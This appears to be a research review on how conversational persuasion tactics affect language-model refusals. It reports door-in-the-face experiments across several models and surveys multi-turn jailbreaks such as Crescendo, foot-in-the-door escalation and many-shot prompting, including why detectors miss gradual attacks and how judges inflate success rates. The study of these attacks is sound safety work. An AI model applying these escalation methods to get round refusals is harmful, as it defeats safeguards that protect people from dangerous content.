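| Model | Cold request | After harmless warm-up | After refused larger request | Change from cold, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% | +36.5 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% | +13.7 |
| Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% | +25.8 |
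| Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% | +16.7 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% | −16.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% | −15.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% | +5.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% | −23.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% | −2.2 |

Compliance rose on four models and fell on three, while the changes on GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash were too small to distinguish from chance. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had similar cold rates, but their compliance moved in opposite directions. On 29 of the 60 questions, the refused request raised compliance on Opus 5 and lowered it on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and no question showed the reverse.

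The four models that gained are all from Anthropic, but so is Haiku 4.5, which lost 16 points. Nine models from three companies are too few to show which traits of a model family affect the result. The rates may also change, because only GPT-5 mini was a fixed version. The companies can update the other eight models without renaming them, so the figures for those models apply to them as they were in August 2026.

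Nothing suggests that the losses came from models detecting the tactic. None of the 5,400 final replies after a refused larger request mentioned persuasion, although a model could react to the tactic without mentioning it.

The gain on Opus 5 is harder to interpret than it appears in the table, because the model often didn't fully refuse the first request. Both judges called its first reply an outright refusal in only 57.5% of conversations. In some of the others, it had already given part or all of the ranking, so naming one institution afterwards added little. Those conversations are closer to foot-in-the-door than to door-in-the-face. Opus 5 answered the target question 42.3% of the time after an outright refusal and at least 97% of the time otherwise.

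Opus 5 tended to refuse the large request outright on subjects where it was also less willing to answer the target question cold. Compared with the cold rates for those same questions, its answer rate after an outright refusal was still 27 to 34 points higher, depending on how the questions are weighted.

In the study by Meincke and colleagues, GPT-5 mini's compliance rose by 33 points after it granted a small request, though with different target requests and a looser definition of compliance. It rose by only 5 points after the model refused a larger request. If refusing one request discouraged compliance with the next as strongly as granting one encouraged it, compliance should have fallen substantially after the refusal.

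### How the baseline changes the conclusion

Gemini 3.1 Pro shows why the choice of comparison matters. Using C for the compliance rate, as before, the change from the cold request is

C(refused larger request) − C(cold) = 1.7 − 24.7 = −23.0 points,

but the change from the harmless warm-up is

C(refused larger request) − C(warm-up) = 1.7 − 0.7 = +1.0 point.

The two results differ by the effect of the warm-up, which is 0.7 − 24.7 = −24.0 points. Refusing appears to make Gemini 3.1 Pro much more likely to refuse again when compared with only the cold baseline, but seems to make almost no difference when compared with only the warm-up baseline.

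The cold baseline is the relevant comparison for a user deciding how to ask, and by that comparison, asking Gemini 3.1 Pro for too much first is clearly a bad idea. This does not show that the model was sticking to its refusal, because its compliance fell just as much after it answered a harmless question.

The warm-up lowered compliance on every model, by 17.8 points on average. Compared with the warm-up, the refused larger request appears to raise compliance on all nine models, even Haiku 4.5, where it cut compliance to less than half the cold rate. Jordan therefore uses the cold request as the baseline for the main results, and notes that using the warm-up instead would change the conclusion for five of the nine models.

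It is unclear why a harmless question would lower compliance, though a factual exchange may make an unsupported opinion seem more out of place. The effect seems specific to these questions, because a similar warm-up made no difference or slightly raised compliance when Jordan used requests from public test sets. The drop is still hard to reconcile with any theory in which helping once makes a model more helpful the next time.

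### Refusing something on another subject

If models simply tended to repeat their last decision, a refusal should carry over more strongly to a question on the same subject than to one on a different subject. Comparing related with unrelated refusals tests this. Both conditions opened with the same 60 large requests, paired with different target questions, so the models refused those requests about equally often. The rates below have their own cold baseline, which differs from the earlier one by up to about two points.

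| Model | Cold request | After unrelated refusal | After related refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 27.2% | 44.0% | 65.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.3% | 3.7% | 18.3% |
| Opus 4.5 | 5.7% | 16.3% | 32.7% |
| Sonnet 5 | 20.0% | 13.5% | 36.3% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 30.8% | 0.3% | 12.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.2% | 35.3% | 41.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 45.8% | 33.0% | 49.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.2% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.8% | 2.0% | 10.2% |

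All nine models complied more often after the related refusal, by 0.7 to 22.8 points. The difference was statistically significant for all but GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A habit of repeating the last decision would have lowered compliance instead. Rankings that the models partly granted cannot explain much of the difference, since counting only conversations in which the model actually refused changed it by at most 3.7 points.

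Jordan concludes that moving to a smaller version of the same request helps on every model, much as a concession does with people. On four of the nine models, however, compliance still stayed below the cold rate. The unrelated refusal alone lowered compliance significantly on five models, by 12 to 31 points, and raised it only on Opus 5 and Opus 4.5.

A sudden change of subject might account for some of that drop. Testing this would require another condition in which the model first answers a harmless question on an unrelated subject. The study did not include one, so it cannot separate the effect of refusing from that of changing the subject.

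### Requests for something usable

The 60 questions were all of one type, in English, and asked only for an opinion. To see whether the effect extended to other refusals, Jordan ran six of the models on requests from ten public test sets. About half of Opus 5's apparent refusals came from a separate filter that Anthropic runs on incoming messages, so those requests never reached the model. Jordan left them out because earlier conversation cannot change what the filter blocks.

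For each model, Jordan kept the refused requests that the model sometimes refused and sometimes answered when asked again. This gave 399 model-request pairs, each tested in one conversation per condition. The refused larger request produced no significant gain in any model. Opus 5 had gained 36.5 points on the opinion questions but lost 13.3 here, though with only 30 requests the true change could be zero. In conversations where the model actually refused the larger request, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 16 points and Gemini 3 Flash lost 28.

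Jordan attributes the difference to what the requests ask for. Most of the refused test-set requests were for something usable, such as instructions, code or a message to send. A smaller version of such a request still asks for the thing that led the model to refuse. The opinion questions don't ask for anything usable in this way.

A comparison within the test sets supports the same conclusion. Having a larger request refused first raised compliance by about 20 points when the target was an opinion or explanation, and lowered it by about 12 when the target was something usable. The 20-point gain is fragile, because in a larger pool of opinion and explanation requests it was only 6 points and not significant.

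The strongest evidence about what models object to comes from rewriting the requests. Jordan took 265 borderline requests for usable content, turned each into a request for an explanation of the same topic, and sent each new version four times, each time in a new conversation. In 263 cases the model never refused. A request refused once can still get through four new trials by chance, but Jordan calculated that only about 29 of the 265 would have done so if rewriting had made no difference.

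These conversations contained no earlier refusal, so they do not show that door-in-the-face works. They do suggest why it would help little here. A user who retreats from instructions to an explanation will probably get the explanation anyway, and a user who retreats to shorter instructions will meet the same objection. The conversations also lack a control that rewords each request while still asking for the usable content. Without it, some of the change could come from the rewording making the requests sound milder.

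### What the refusal ruled out

Jordan proposes that a model continues the policy stated in its refusal, so its later responses depend on how much that refusal ruled out. For 53 of the 60 opinion questions, the model based its cold refusals on a lack of knowledge, saying that it would only be guessing. A model that has declined to produce an objective ranking for that reason can still offer a personal opinion without contradicting itself, but one that has refused to write harmful instructions because they are harmful would contradict itself by writing a shorter set.

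This is still a consistency explanation, but a more specific one than a tendency to keep refusing. It can explain why a related refusal lowered compliance less than an unrelated one, since only the related refusal made clear that the model objected to an objective ranking. It explains less well why unrelated refusals lowered compliance on most models, since they ruled out nothing about the target question. Jordan treats this as a separate reaction to earlier turns that varies by model family, which describes the difference between Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro without explaining it.

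The evidence for the proposal is also indirect, because Jordan studied only the models' replies, not their internal workings. One preregistered prediction was that Opus 5 would not change its answer on questions it had refused because answering would be wrong. None of the 60 questions clearly drew that kind of refusal, so the experiment could not test this prediction.

Opus 5 ended 90% of its replies to the larger request by offering to do something else, compared with 66% for Haiku 4.5. In the test-set conversations, the target request was much more likely to succeed if such an offer had already covered it. But the link disappeared after Jordan accounted for the content of the target request and whether the model had really refused the larger one, so the offers may not have caused the higher success rate.

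Jordan suggests testing this by putting the same refusal in the transcript with and without an offer. An experimenter could also give Gemini 3.1 Pro a transcript containing Opus 5's refusal, and give Opus 5 one containing Gemini's. If compliance depended on the text of the refusal, the two models would differ mainly in how they refuse. If it depended on which model read the transcript, they would differ in how they respond to an earlier refusal, whatever its wording.

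## Gradual conversations and what changes inside the model

The experiments so far placed one exchange before the target request and tallied the model's responses. A longer build-up gives commitment more time to develop, but it also changes more of the context. The best-known demonstration is Crescendo, which Mark Russinovich, Ahmed Salem and Ronen Eldan of Microsoft introduced in 2024. In this form of incremental escalation, the user starts with harmless questions and builds on the model's replies.

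*One-Shot is Enough* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that Crescendo originally scored 98% on GPT-4 and 100% on Gemini Pro. Both models are long out of date, so these scores are mainly of historical interest. Later work used Crescendo to study the inside of a model, where researchers can compare how it processes the same harmful reply with and without the conversation that led to it.

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) made this comparison on two versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open chat model from Meta. One was the original, with standard safety training, and the other was a version that Andy Zou and colleagues had hardened with a defence called circuit breakers.

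Circuit breakers act on the model's internal representations. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a model computes a long list of numbers at each of its layers, the successive stages of the computation. This list is the token's representation, and one can picture it as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. Circuit-breaker training takes examples of harmful replies and turns the hardened model's arrows away from the original model's by minimising

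max(0, cos(r_original, r_hardened)),

where the cosine is 1 for arrows that point the same way and 0 for arrows at right angles. This interferes with writing a harmful reply, and the hardened model sometimes produces nonsense instead. A second part of the training keeps the arrows for harmless examples roughly where they were.

Bullwinkel and colleagues had an attacker model run Crescendo against a model and a version of it hardened with circuit breakers, 20 times each for ten harmful objectives. The attacker had up to ten turns per attack and could withdraw and retry up to ten messages. A judge model scored 64.2% of the attacks on the original model as successful, and 54.2% on the hardened one. Zou's team had found that single-message attacks of kinds not used in training succeeded only 3.8% of the time on average against circuit breakers.

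The 54.2% and 3.8% figures come from different studies with different attacks and scoring, so the gap between them is only a rough measure of what gradual steering adds. Crescendo also benefited from being able to withdraw messages. Success rates on the hardened model ranged from 7.1% to 94.4% across objectives. With 20 attacks per objective, every rate should be a multiple of 5%, but most are not, so the count must have excluded some attacks.

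### One reply with more and less history

Because the judge model's verdicts did not always match their own definition of success, the researchers carried out five successful attacks by hand, each on a different objective, and studied only those in depth.

For each of the five, they kept the final harmful reply fixed and varied how much of the conversation came before it. If a conversation has n turns, each made up of a user message p and a reply r, the model received only the last k turns:

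p₍ₙ₋ₖ₊₁₎, r₍ₙ₋ₖ₊₁₎, …, pₙ, rₙ.

The model's input ranged from the last message and the final reply (k = 1) to the whole conversation (k = n). The researchers examined the representations of the tokens in the final reply, rₙ. Those tokens were the same every time, so any change in their representations had to come from the history.

To label the representations, the researchers trained a small neural network to classify whether a token came from a harmful or a harmless exchange. They trained it on 2,400 exchanges of each kind, each with one message and one reply. On tokens kept out of training, it was right 99.7% of the time for the original model and 99.9% for the hardened one. The researchers then calculated the percentage of tokens in each final Crescendo reply that the classifier labeled harmful.

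That percentage tended to fall as the model saw more of the conversation. In four of the five conversations, the drop was sharpest between one turn and two. With the full history, the reply looked more like the harmless examples than the harmful ones. When the researchers replaced the history with a blunt statement of the objective, the same reply looked much more harmful.

Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that Crescendo works because no message along the way is explicitly harmful, so the model's representations stay in a harmless region and it keeps answering. By the last turn, the context contains everything the model needs to write the harmful reply, and the model still represents that reply as harmless.

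However, the sharp drop from one turn to two may have a simpler cause. The last message of a gradual conversation can be a fragment that makes little sense alone, and adding the previous turn shows what it refers to. The researchers also supplied the final reply in every condition, so their measurements show how the model represents a harmful reply already in its context, but not how likely it was to write that reply.

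A test of a different detector also suggests that gradual conversations differ from the single messages that safety tools are trained on. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) measured detection by AUC, the chance that the detector rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless conversation, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Given one turn at a time, the detector scored 0.81 on a set of attacks written by people and 0.50 on successful Crescendo conversations. Given three turns together, it scored well below 0.5 on Crescendo, which means it tended to rate the attacks as less suspicious than harmless conversations. Attackers rarely stated the harmful request directly, and the innocent early turns diluted the few warning signs.

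### Three explanations and their predictions

One of three explanations for why a gradual conversation works is that the model may not recognise the last request as harmful in its innocent setting, and so does not refuse it.

The other two are a commitment effect, in which the model stays consistent with its own replies, and pattern continuation, in which it follows a pattern in the context no matter who wrote the earlier answers.

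These explanations predict different results when an experimenter alters the conversation.

| Change to the conversation | Consistency with own replies | Continuing a pattern | Failure to recognise harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present the earlier replies as the user's text | Less compliance | Little change | Little change |
| Hide the earlier replies and keep the user's messages | Less compliance | Less compliance | Little change if the user's messages look innocent enough |
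| End with a blunt target request | Still above the cold rate | Still above the cold rate | Close to the cold rate |
| Use only invented examples of another assistant complying | Close to the cold rate | Above the cold rate | Close to the cold rate |

More than one of these explanations may apply to the same conversation. Foot-in-the-door may also work for a different reason from Crescendo. In the PNAS study by Meincke and colleagues, the user named the regulated substance in the target request, so an innocent-looking last message cannot explain the rise in compliance there.

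### Who wrote the earlier replies

Two of the tests by Bullwinkel and colleagues are directly relevant to commitment. In one, they put the whole conversation history, including the model's replies, into a single user message. This kept the content but removed the markers showing which parts the model wrote. The share of tokens that looked harmful was nearly the same as in the original conversation, and the hardened model still produced the harmful content in four of the five cases.

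This is close to the authorship control needed to support a claim about commitment. Changing the apparent author made almost no difference, which suggests that the content caused most of the effect.

Removing the markers may not hide who wrote the text, though. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) measured whom a model internally treated as the speaker. This depended more on the style of the text than on the markers around it, and text in the model's own style was especially hard to pass off as someone else's. A model might therefore still treat its earlier replies as its own when they arrive in a user's message. A better test of authorship would rewrite those replies in a typical user's style and keep the content the same.

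In the other test, the researchers hid the model's earlier replies from the final one but left the user's messages visible. This made the final reply look more harmful in some conversations, so the earlier replies had been helping to make it look innocent. In others it changed little, and the researchers suspect the user's messages had more influence there.

Hiding a reply removes its information as well as the evidence that the model complied, so a change in the model's behavior is only weak evidence for commitment. Finding no change counts against it. If the researchers blocked access to the earlier replies only while the model wrote its final one, some of their content could still have reached the final reply through the user's later messages, because the model had processed those messages with access to the earlier replies.

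In ordinary conversations too, models often don't need their own earlier replies. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that replacing those replies with one-sentence summaries often left the quality of later answers unchanged. But 36.4% of the user messages in that study made sense without the earlier conversation, whereas Crescendo deliberately builds on what the model has said.

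A more direct test of consistency used opinions instead of harmful requests. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, asked 22 open models a yes/no question, inserted either "Yes" or "No" as the model's answer, and then asked a second question about the same thing. For example, a question about whether chess is a sport might come before one about whether it is mainly a hobby. The test covered 3,600 pairs of questions and measured

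κ = ℓ(Yes to the second question | first answer Yes) − ℓ(Yes to the second question | first answer No),

where ℓ is the logarithm of the odds. A positive κ means that the second answer moved towards the first. The two versions of each conversation differed by one token, so that token must have caused any difference in the second answer.

The first answer did affect the second, but often in the opposite direction. In 15 of the 19 models with chat training, κ was positive for fewer than half of the pairs. Some of these reversals are reasonable, since someone who calls chess a sport may be less inclined to call it mainly a hobby. But this cannot explain why, in one Qwen model, κ was positive for 12% of pairs when the model's standing instructions cast it as a survey respondent and for 81% when they cast it as an assistant.

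Armstrong also compared three models before and after chat training. The share of pairs with a positive κ fell from 63% to 44% in one, from 74% to 52% in another, and from 93% to 48% in the third. These results fit the suggestion that models learn to continue lists of similar answers from ordinary text, before any fine-tuning. They don't support the idea that fine-tuning teaches models to keep their commitments, although results for one-word opinions may not apply to refusals.

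Armstrong calls the effect self-commitment, but the test varied only the answer, not who gave it, so the model might have responded the same way to another person's "Yes" or "No". Removing a single direction from the models' representations eliminated at least 83% of the effect in every model, while removing a random direction left most of it. Testing gradual conversations with the first direction removed could show whether this mechanism matters there, though in a few models the removal also changed many answers to questions asked on their own.

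### Examples the model never wrote

Many-shot prompting fills the context with invented examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, then adds a new request. The model itself has not complied with any of the earlier requests, so it has no past compliance to stay consistent with. *Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Anil et al., 2024) still found that the technique made models comply, and that its effect grew predictably with the number of examples, up to hundreds.

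The growth follows a power law. If P(n) is the probability that the model gives a particular harmful reply after n examples, then approximately

−ln P(n) = C · n^(−α),

where C and α are constants for a given model and task. As an invented example, take C = 4 and α = 0.5. The probability is then about 2% after one example, 14% after four, 37% after 16 and 61% after 64. Each fourfold increase in examples halves the left side of the equation.

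Anthropic's summary of the research, *Many-shot jailbreaking*, reports the same kind of power law when models learn harmless tasks from examples. This is good evidence that the models are continuing a pattern, since a sense of commitment would not explain why they improve at ordinary tasks in the same way. Anil et al. also found that many-shot prompting tended to work better on larger models. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reproduced the power law on the newer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

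According to Schaeffer, who co-wrote the original research, training models to resist many-shot prompting raised the number of examples needed but did not change the scaling law. In the invented example, if training doubled C to 8, an attacker would need 256 examples instead of 64 to reach 61%, but adding more would still help. Changing the prompt worked better, in one case cutting the success rate from 61% to 2%.

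*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) reports that, as harmful examples accumulate, the model's internal representation of the new request moves away from the region associated with refusal. Adding one example of safe behaviour at the end counteracted this shift. Similarly, in the experiment by Wei and colleagues that Jordan cites, invented refusals made attacks fail more often. The models thus seem to treat harmful requests the way the examples in their context do.

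But a Crescendo conversation may have only a few turns, most of them harmless, unlike many-shot prompting, which can use hundreds of harmful examples. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) notes that research on such attacks has mainly used contexts where every example is harmful. It is therefore unclear how much a few harmless answers encourage a model to grant a harmful request. In Jordan's study, one harmless answer lowered compliance in all nine models.

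Earlier turns can also change the role a model is playing. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) used internal representations to measure how far three open models had moved from their usual assistant role. In one experiment, the first turn gave the model one of 275 roles and asked it something unrelated, and the second asked a harmful question. The further the model had moved from its usual role in the first turn, the more often it gave a harmful answer in the second (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). The model had not granted any harmful request beforehand, so the first turn raised compliance without committing the model to anything harmful.

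Over longer conversations, the content of the latest user message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in how far the models were from that role, but only 10% of the variation in how far they had moved since their previous reply. The researchers conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on its previous position. This differs from a person becoming more committed with every step. However, a measure of role may miss changes in willingness to comply.

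### One message without the replies

Ha and colleagues took 537 conversations in which people had gotten harmful replies from language models, and combined the user's messages from each into a single message, leaving out the model's replies. Across four language models, the attack success rate was 70.6% to 95.9%, up to 17.5 percentage points higher than for the original conversations. The back-and-forth was evidently unnecessary for many of these attacks.

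The comparison favours the single messages, because the researchers made three versions of each and counted only the most harmful result, while the original conversation had just one chance. If the original and each version all had a 50% chance of success, and the results were independent, at least one of the three versions would succeed 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³). Results for real versions of the same attack are not independent, so the advantage would be smaller. The models also date from 2024.

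Putting all the requests in a single message does not completely rule out commitment effects either. The model may answer the milder requests first, so its own compliant text is already in the context when it reaches the harmful one. To exclude this, an experimenter would have to ask the model to answer only the last request.

### Recognising harm and refusing it

If gradual conversations work because the last request looks innocent, most of the effect should disappear when that request is openly harmful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) provides a small test. It took harmful requests from two public test sets and placed before each one a harmless question on the same topic and the model's answer. An internal signal associated with refusal appeared for 93.0% of the requests when they came first and for 89.5% when they followed the harmless exchange.

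One harmless exchange is a weak build-up, so the small drop does not rule out commitment or pattern continuation over a longer conversation. But it suggests that a helpful answer on the same topic is not enough to disguise an explicit request. Crescendo's last message is usually worded differently from a request made without any build-up, so the wording alone may account for some of the attack's success.

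Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, question whether models fail to recognise harm. They ran three gradual attack methods, including Crescendo, on three open models with seven to nine billion parameters. Unlike Bullwinkel and colleagues, they measured representations at the end of the user's message, before the model replied.

They subtracted the average representation for harmless goals from the average for harmful ones on matched topics to get a direction associated with harm. They then tested whether this direction could separate new harmful conversations from new harmless ones. It generally did so better in later turns, and best when the full conversation was included. They argue from this that gradual attacks do not work by suppressing the model's representation of harm.

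They also computed a direction that separated successful attacks from failed ones, as a rough stand-in for refusal, and found that it was only weakly aligned with the direction for harm. This agrees with *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), which found that whether a model refuses may not match its internal representation of how harmful a request is. In a gradual conversation, a model might therefore represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

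However, Husieva and Alvarez acknowledge that later messages in an attack may simply be more explicit, which would make them easier to separate from harmless ones. Their results are also correlational, because they did not test whether changing either direction would change what the model did. A direction that researchers can find in a model's representations may not affect its replies.

Bullwinkel's results and those of Husieva and Alvarez may both be right. Bullwinkel's classifier learned to detect harm from single exchanges, while the directions that worked best for Husieva and Alvarez came from whole conversations. Harm that builds up gradually may be detectable in the model's representations but look different there from harm in a single message. If so, refusal training based mostly on single messages could miss it, which is one reason to train defences on whole conversations.

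Husieva and Alvarez found that combining a conversation into one message generally made harm less detectable, but Bullwinkel and colleagues found almost no change. The first study measured the user's message and the second measured the final reply, so turn markers may affect how a model processes a request more than how it represents an answer already in its context.

It is also unclear whether Bullwinkel's classifier detected harm. The researchers acknowledge that it may have responded to some other difference between its training examples and Crescendo conversations. *False Sense of Security* (2025) shows how serious this problem can be. Its classifiers, which read models' internal states to detect harmful requests, were more than 98% accurate on familiar kinds of data, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on unfamiliar kinds.

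The accuracies of 99.7% and 99.9% may be overstated because Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a random split of tokens, so tokens from the same reply could have appeared in both the training and test sets. Assigning each whole reply to only one set would have been a harder test. They also did not place the same harmful replies after long, unrelated conversations. If those replies still looked harmless to the classifier, it might have been responding to the presence of earlier turns rather than to gradual steering.

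All five conversations were successful attacks, so there were no failed ones for comparison. Both versions of the model were small and wrote no reasoning before their replies. A reasoning model can restate the user's request in its reasoning before answering, and might spell out what the last message left unsaid.

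## Automated escalation and how its success is counted

Researchers who look inside models study gradually escalating conversations a few at a time, while automated methods can run one for each of a hundred or more harmful requests. A method's attack success rate is the share of requests for which it gets a reply judged harmful. Reported rates are often very high. One method, named after the foot-in-the-door technique, had a reported average of 94%, but when other researchers reran it and scored the replies more strictly, its rate on GPT-4o was below 20%.

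### Twelve steps towards a harmful request

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Foot In The Door*, asked eight models a series of milder questions leading up to each of 60 harmful ones. The attack success rate averaged 83.9%, compared with 0% to 15% when they asked the harmful questions directly. They attributed this to consistency, arguing that a model that has answered a mild question keeps answering to avoid contradicting itself. But the method also reworded the harmful question and tried again after a refusal, so the rates do not support consistency over other explanations.

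Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 to label the replies, and an answer with warnings counted as a success. On 96 conversations that were also labelled by hand, GPT-4 missed about 1% of the successes but got 9% of all labels wrong, so nearly all its mistakes were failures counted as successes.

Weng, Jin and colleagues (2025) developed the idea further in *Foot-In-The-Door*. They hypothesized that a model that has answered a slightly harmful request becomes more likely to answer a more harmful one. Their software works through twelve increasingly harmful requests. When the model refuses one, the software either adds a milder step or gets the model to revise its previous reply.

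The 94% is an average over seven models on the 100 requests of JailbreakBench, a public test set. The average was 91% on 80 requests from another set, HarmBench. Five of the seven were small open models with seven or eight billion parameters, and the other two were GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. For GPT-4o, the text gives 93% and 90%, but the results table gives 88% and 84%, and the published averages match the table.

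Weng and colleagues call this process "self-corruption", in which the model's replies drift away from its trained behaviour and each slightly more harmful reply makes the next one easier to obtain. They had GPT-4o rate the harmfulness of the replies from 1 to 5, and the average rose from 2.32 at the first step to 4.23 at the twelfth. They take this to mean that the model's safety training weakens as the conversation goes on. But the requests also became more harmful, which would raise the ratings even if the model's willingness to answer never changed. Sending the same request at different points in the conversation would test the claim properly. They describe their analysis of self-corruption as preliminary.

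### Intermediate steps and earlier replies

Weng and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see how much each contributed. These are the success rates on JailbreakBench for four of the models.

| Model | Full method | Without revising replies | Without revising replies or adding steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 91% | 75% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98% | 63% | 59% |
| Qwen2-7B | 95% | 75% | 76% |
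| Qwen1.5-7B | 94% | 81% | 80% |

On average, success fell by 17 points when the software stopped having the model revise its replies, and by another 5 when it also stopped adding steps after a refusal. The added steps made a clear difference only on Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers did not test removing the added steps alone, which might have changed how much of the drop was attributed to each feature.

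With both parts gone, the method still succeeded on 59% to 80% of requests. The original series of twelve requests remained, so the small effect of adding steps doesn't show that gradual steps are unimportant. Success also rose as the series got longer, up to about nine to twelve steps. A longer series makes each step smaller, but it also produces more text on the subject and gives the software more chances to recover from a refusal.

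Revising a reply has a similar problem. It brings the model's earlier text closer to what the user wanted, which could strengthen a commitment, but it also adds harmful material to the context. The 17-point fall combines both effects.

Another test kept only part of each finished conversation. One version kept steps 9 to 12, while another kept the first three steps and then jumped to step 12. The version with the later steps worked better, although the model had complied three times before the final request in both, so the number of times it had complied can't explain the difference. Commitment could still explain it if complying at step 11 commits the model to more than complying at step 3, but the later replies also contain material much closer to the target request.

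Weng and colleagues attribute the result to the smooth rise in harmfulness, which is interrupted when the series jumps from step 3 to step 12. But their two versions also differ in how close the steps come to the target. A series that went 1, 2, 11, 12 would help separate the two explanations, because it would break the smooth rise while keeping some of the material close to the target.

They also gave other models complete conversations with one model, including its replies. Conversations with Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on 76% of requests when transferred to Mistral-7B, 74% on Qwen2-7B and 70% on GPT-4o mini. These models therefore gave harmful answers after replies they had not written. The full method, which could adapt to each refusal, unlike a ready-made conversation, had reached 95% or 96% on the same three models.

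This result fits poorly with the name "self-corruption", but it doesn't rule out a commitment effect. If the borrowed replies appeared as the model's own turns, nothing in the conversation indicated that another model wrote them.

### Five methods and three judges

*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this method and four others on the same 159 requests from HarmBench. The other four were Crescendo; Chain of Attack, which steers the conversation according to how close its meaning is to the target; ActorBreaker, which approaches the target through people or things connected with it; and X-Teaming, which plans several different approaches in advance. Every conversation had at most five turns, and the same open model wrote the attacking messages for all five methods.

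Zhang and colleagues varied the budget and the judge, both of which had differed across earlier studies. The large budget allowed up to 50 exchanges with the target model per request, while the small one allowed ten, with no fresh start after a failed conversation. The five methods came with three sets of instructions for a judge model between them. Zhang and colleagues ran each set on GPT-4o and compared the success rate from a method's own judge with the rate when all three judges had to agree.

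| Method | Target model | Own judge, large budget | Own judge, small budget | All three judges, large budget | All three judges, small budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foot-in-the-door | GPT-4o | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Foot-in-the-door | GPT-5 | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| Crescendo | GPT-4o | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| Crescendo | GPT-5 | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |
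| Chain of Attack | GPT-4o | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| Chain of Attack | GPT-5 | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| ActorBreaker | GPT-4o | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |
| ActorBreaker | GPT-5 | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| X-Teaming | GPT-4o | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% |
| X-Teaming | GPT-5 | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |

With the large budget, the foot-in-the-door method succeeded on 138 of the 159 requests on GPT-4o by its own judge, but on only 28 when all three had to agree. On GPT-5, it fell from 113 requests to 19. Crescendo lost much less, and went from well behind the foot-in-the-door method to well ahead of it on GPT-4o. Two Llama 3 models showed the same pattern. (GPT-5, the newest of the four targets, came out in August 2025, so none of these rates describes current frontier models.)

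The drop came from the scoring rather than from a poor copy of the original method. The copy had only five turns, too few for the original's twelve steps, but by its own judge it still scored 86.8% on GPT-4o. That is close to the 84% in Weng and colleagues' table, which covers a different selection of HarmBench requests.

### What counts as an answer

Many replies in long conversations are neither refusals nor complete answers. For example, when a user asks for a three-part plan, the model might warn against it, describe two parts in some detail and leave out the third.

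The judge from the foot-in-the-door study would probably count this as a success, because its instructions are to look for specific harmful details that address the request and to disregard warnings. The instructions for the judge from Chain of Attack could support either verdict. They call for a comprehensive answer, which this is not, but they also include an example of a success in which the reply declines and then offers something on the topic anyway. The third judge, which Crescendo, ActorBreaker and X-Teaming all used in the benchmark, scores replies from 1 to 5 and gives a 5 only to those that fulfil the request without deviation. It would more likely give the incomplete plan a 3 or 4.

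Part of the disagreement is therefore about what to measure. The people who labelled replies for *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) counted partial compliance as harmful, whether or not the information was correct. That standard suits a study of refusal better than a study of danger. In the invented example, the model has stopped refusing, even though the user doesn't have the plan. Similarly, for some of the 110 requests that the foot-in-the-door method lost on GPT-4o, escalation may have weakened the refusal without producing a full answer.

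The foot-in-the-door method also seems to produce replies that its own judge is unusually likely to count as successes. That judge and the one from Chain of Attack generally produced similar success rates, but on the foot-in-the-door method the Chain of Attack judge counted less than half as many successes. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a judge designed for one attack can be fitted too closely to it.

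Crescendo's small loss also calls for caution, because its own judge was already the strictest of the three and adding the other two removed few successes. If each run ended at the first reply its own judge accepted, Crescendo conversations continued until a reply met a strict standard, while foot-in-the-door conversations could stop at a partial answer. Some of those might have reached a complete answer under a stricter judge, in which case the unanimous rate understates what the foot-in-the-door method can do.

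Requiring agreement reduces false successes at the cost of missing real ones. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the expected rate for one attempt per request as

reported rate = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α),

where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. As an invented example, take α = 50%, TPR = 90% and FPR = 20%. One judge would report 55%. If three such judges made their mistakes independently, all three would accept 73% of the real successes (0.9³) and 0.8% of the failures (0.2³), for a reported rate of about 37%. One judge overstates the true 50% a little, and unanimity understates it by more.

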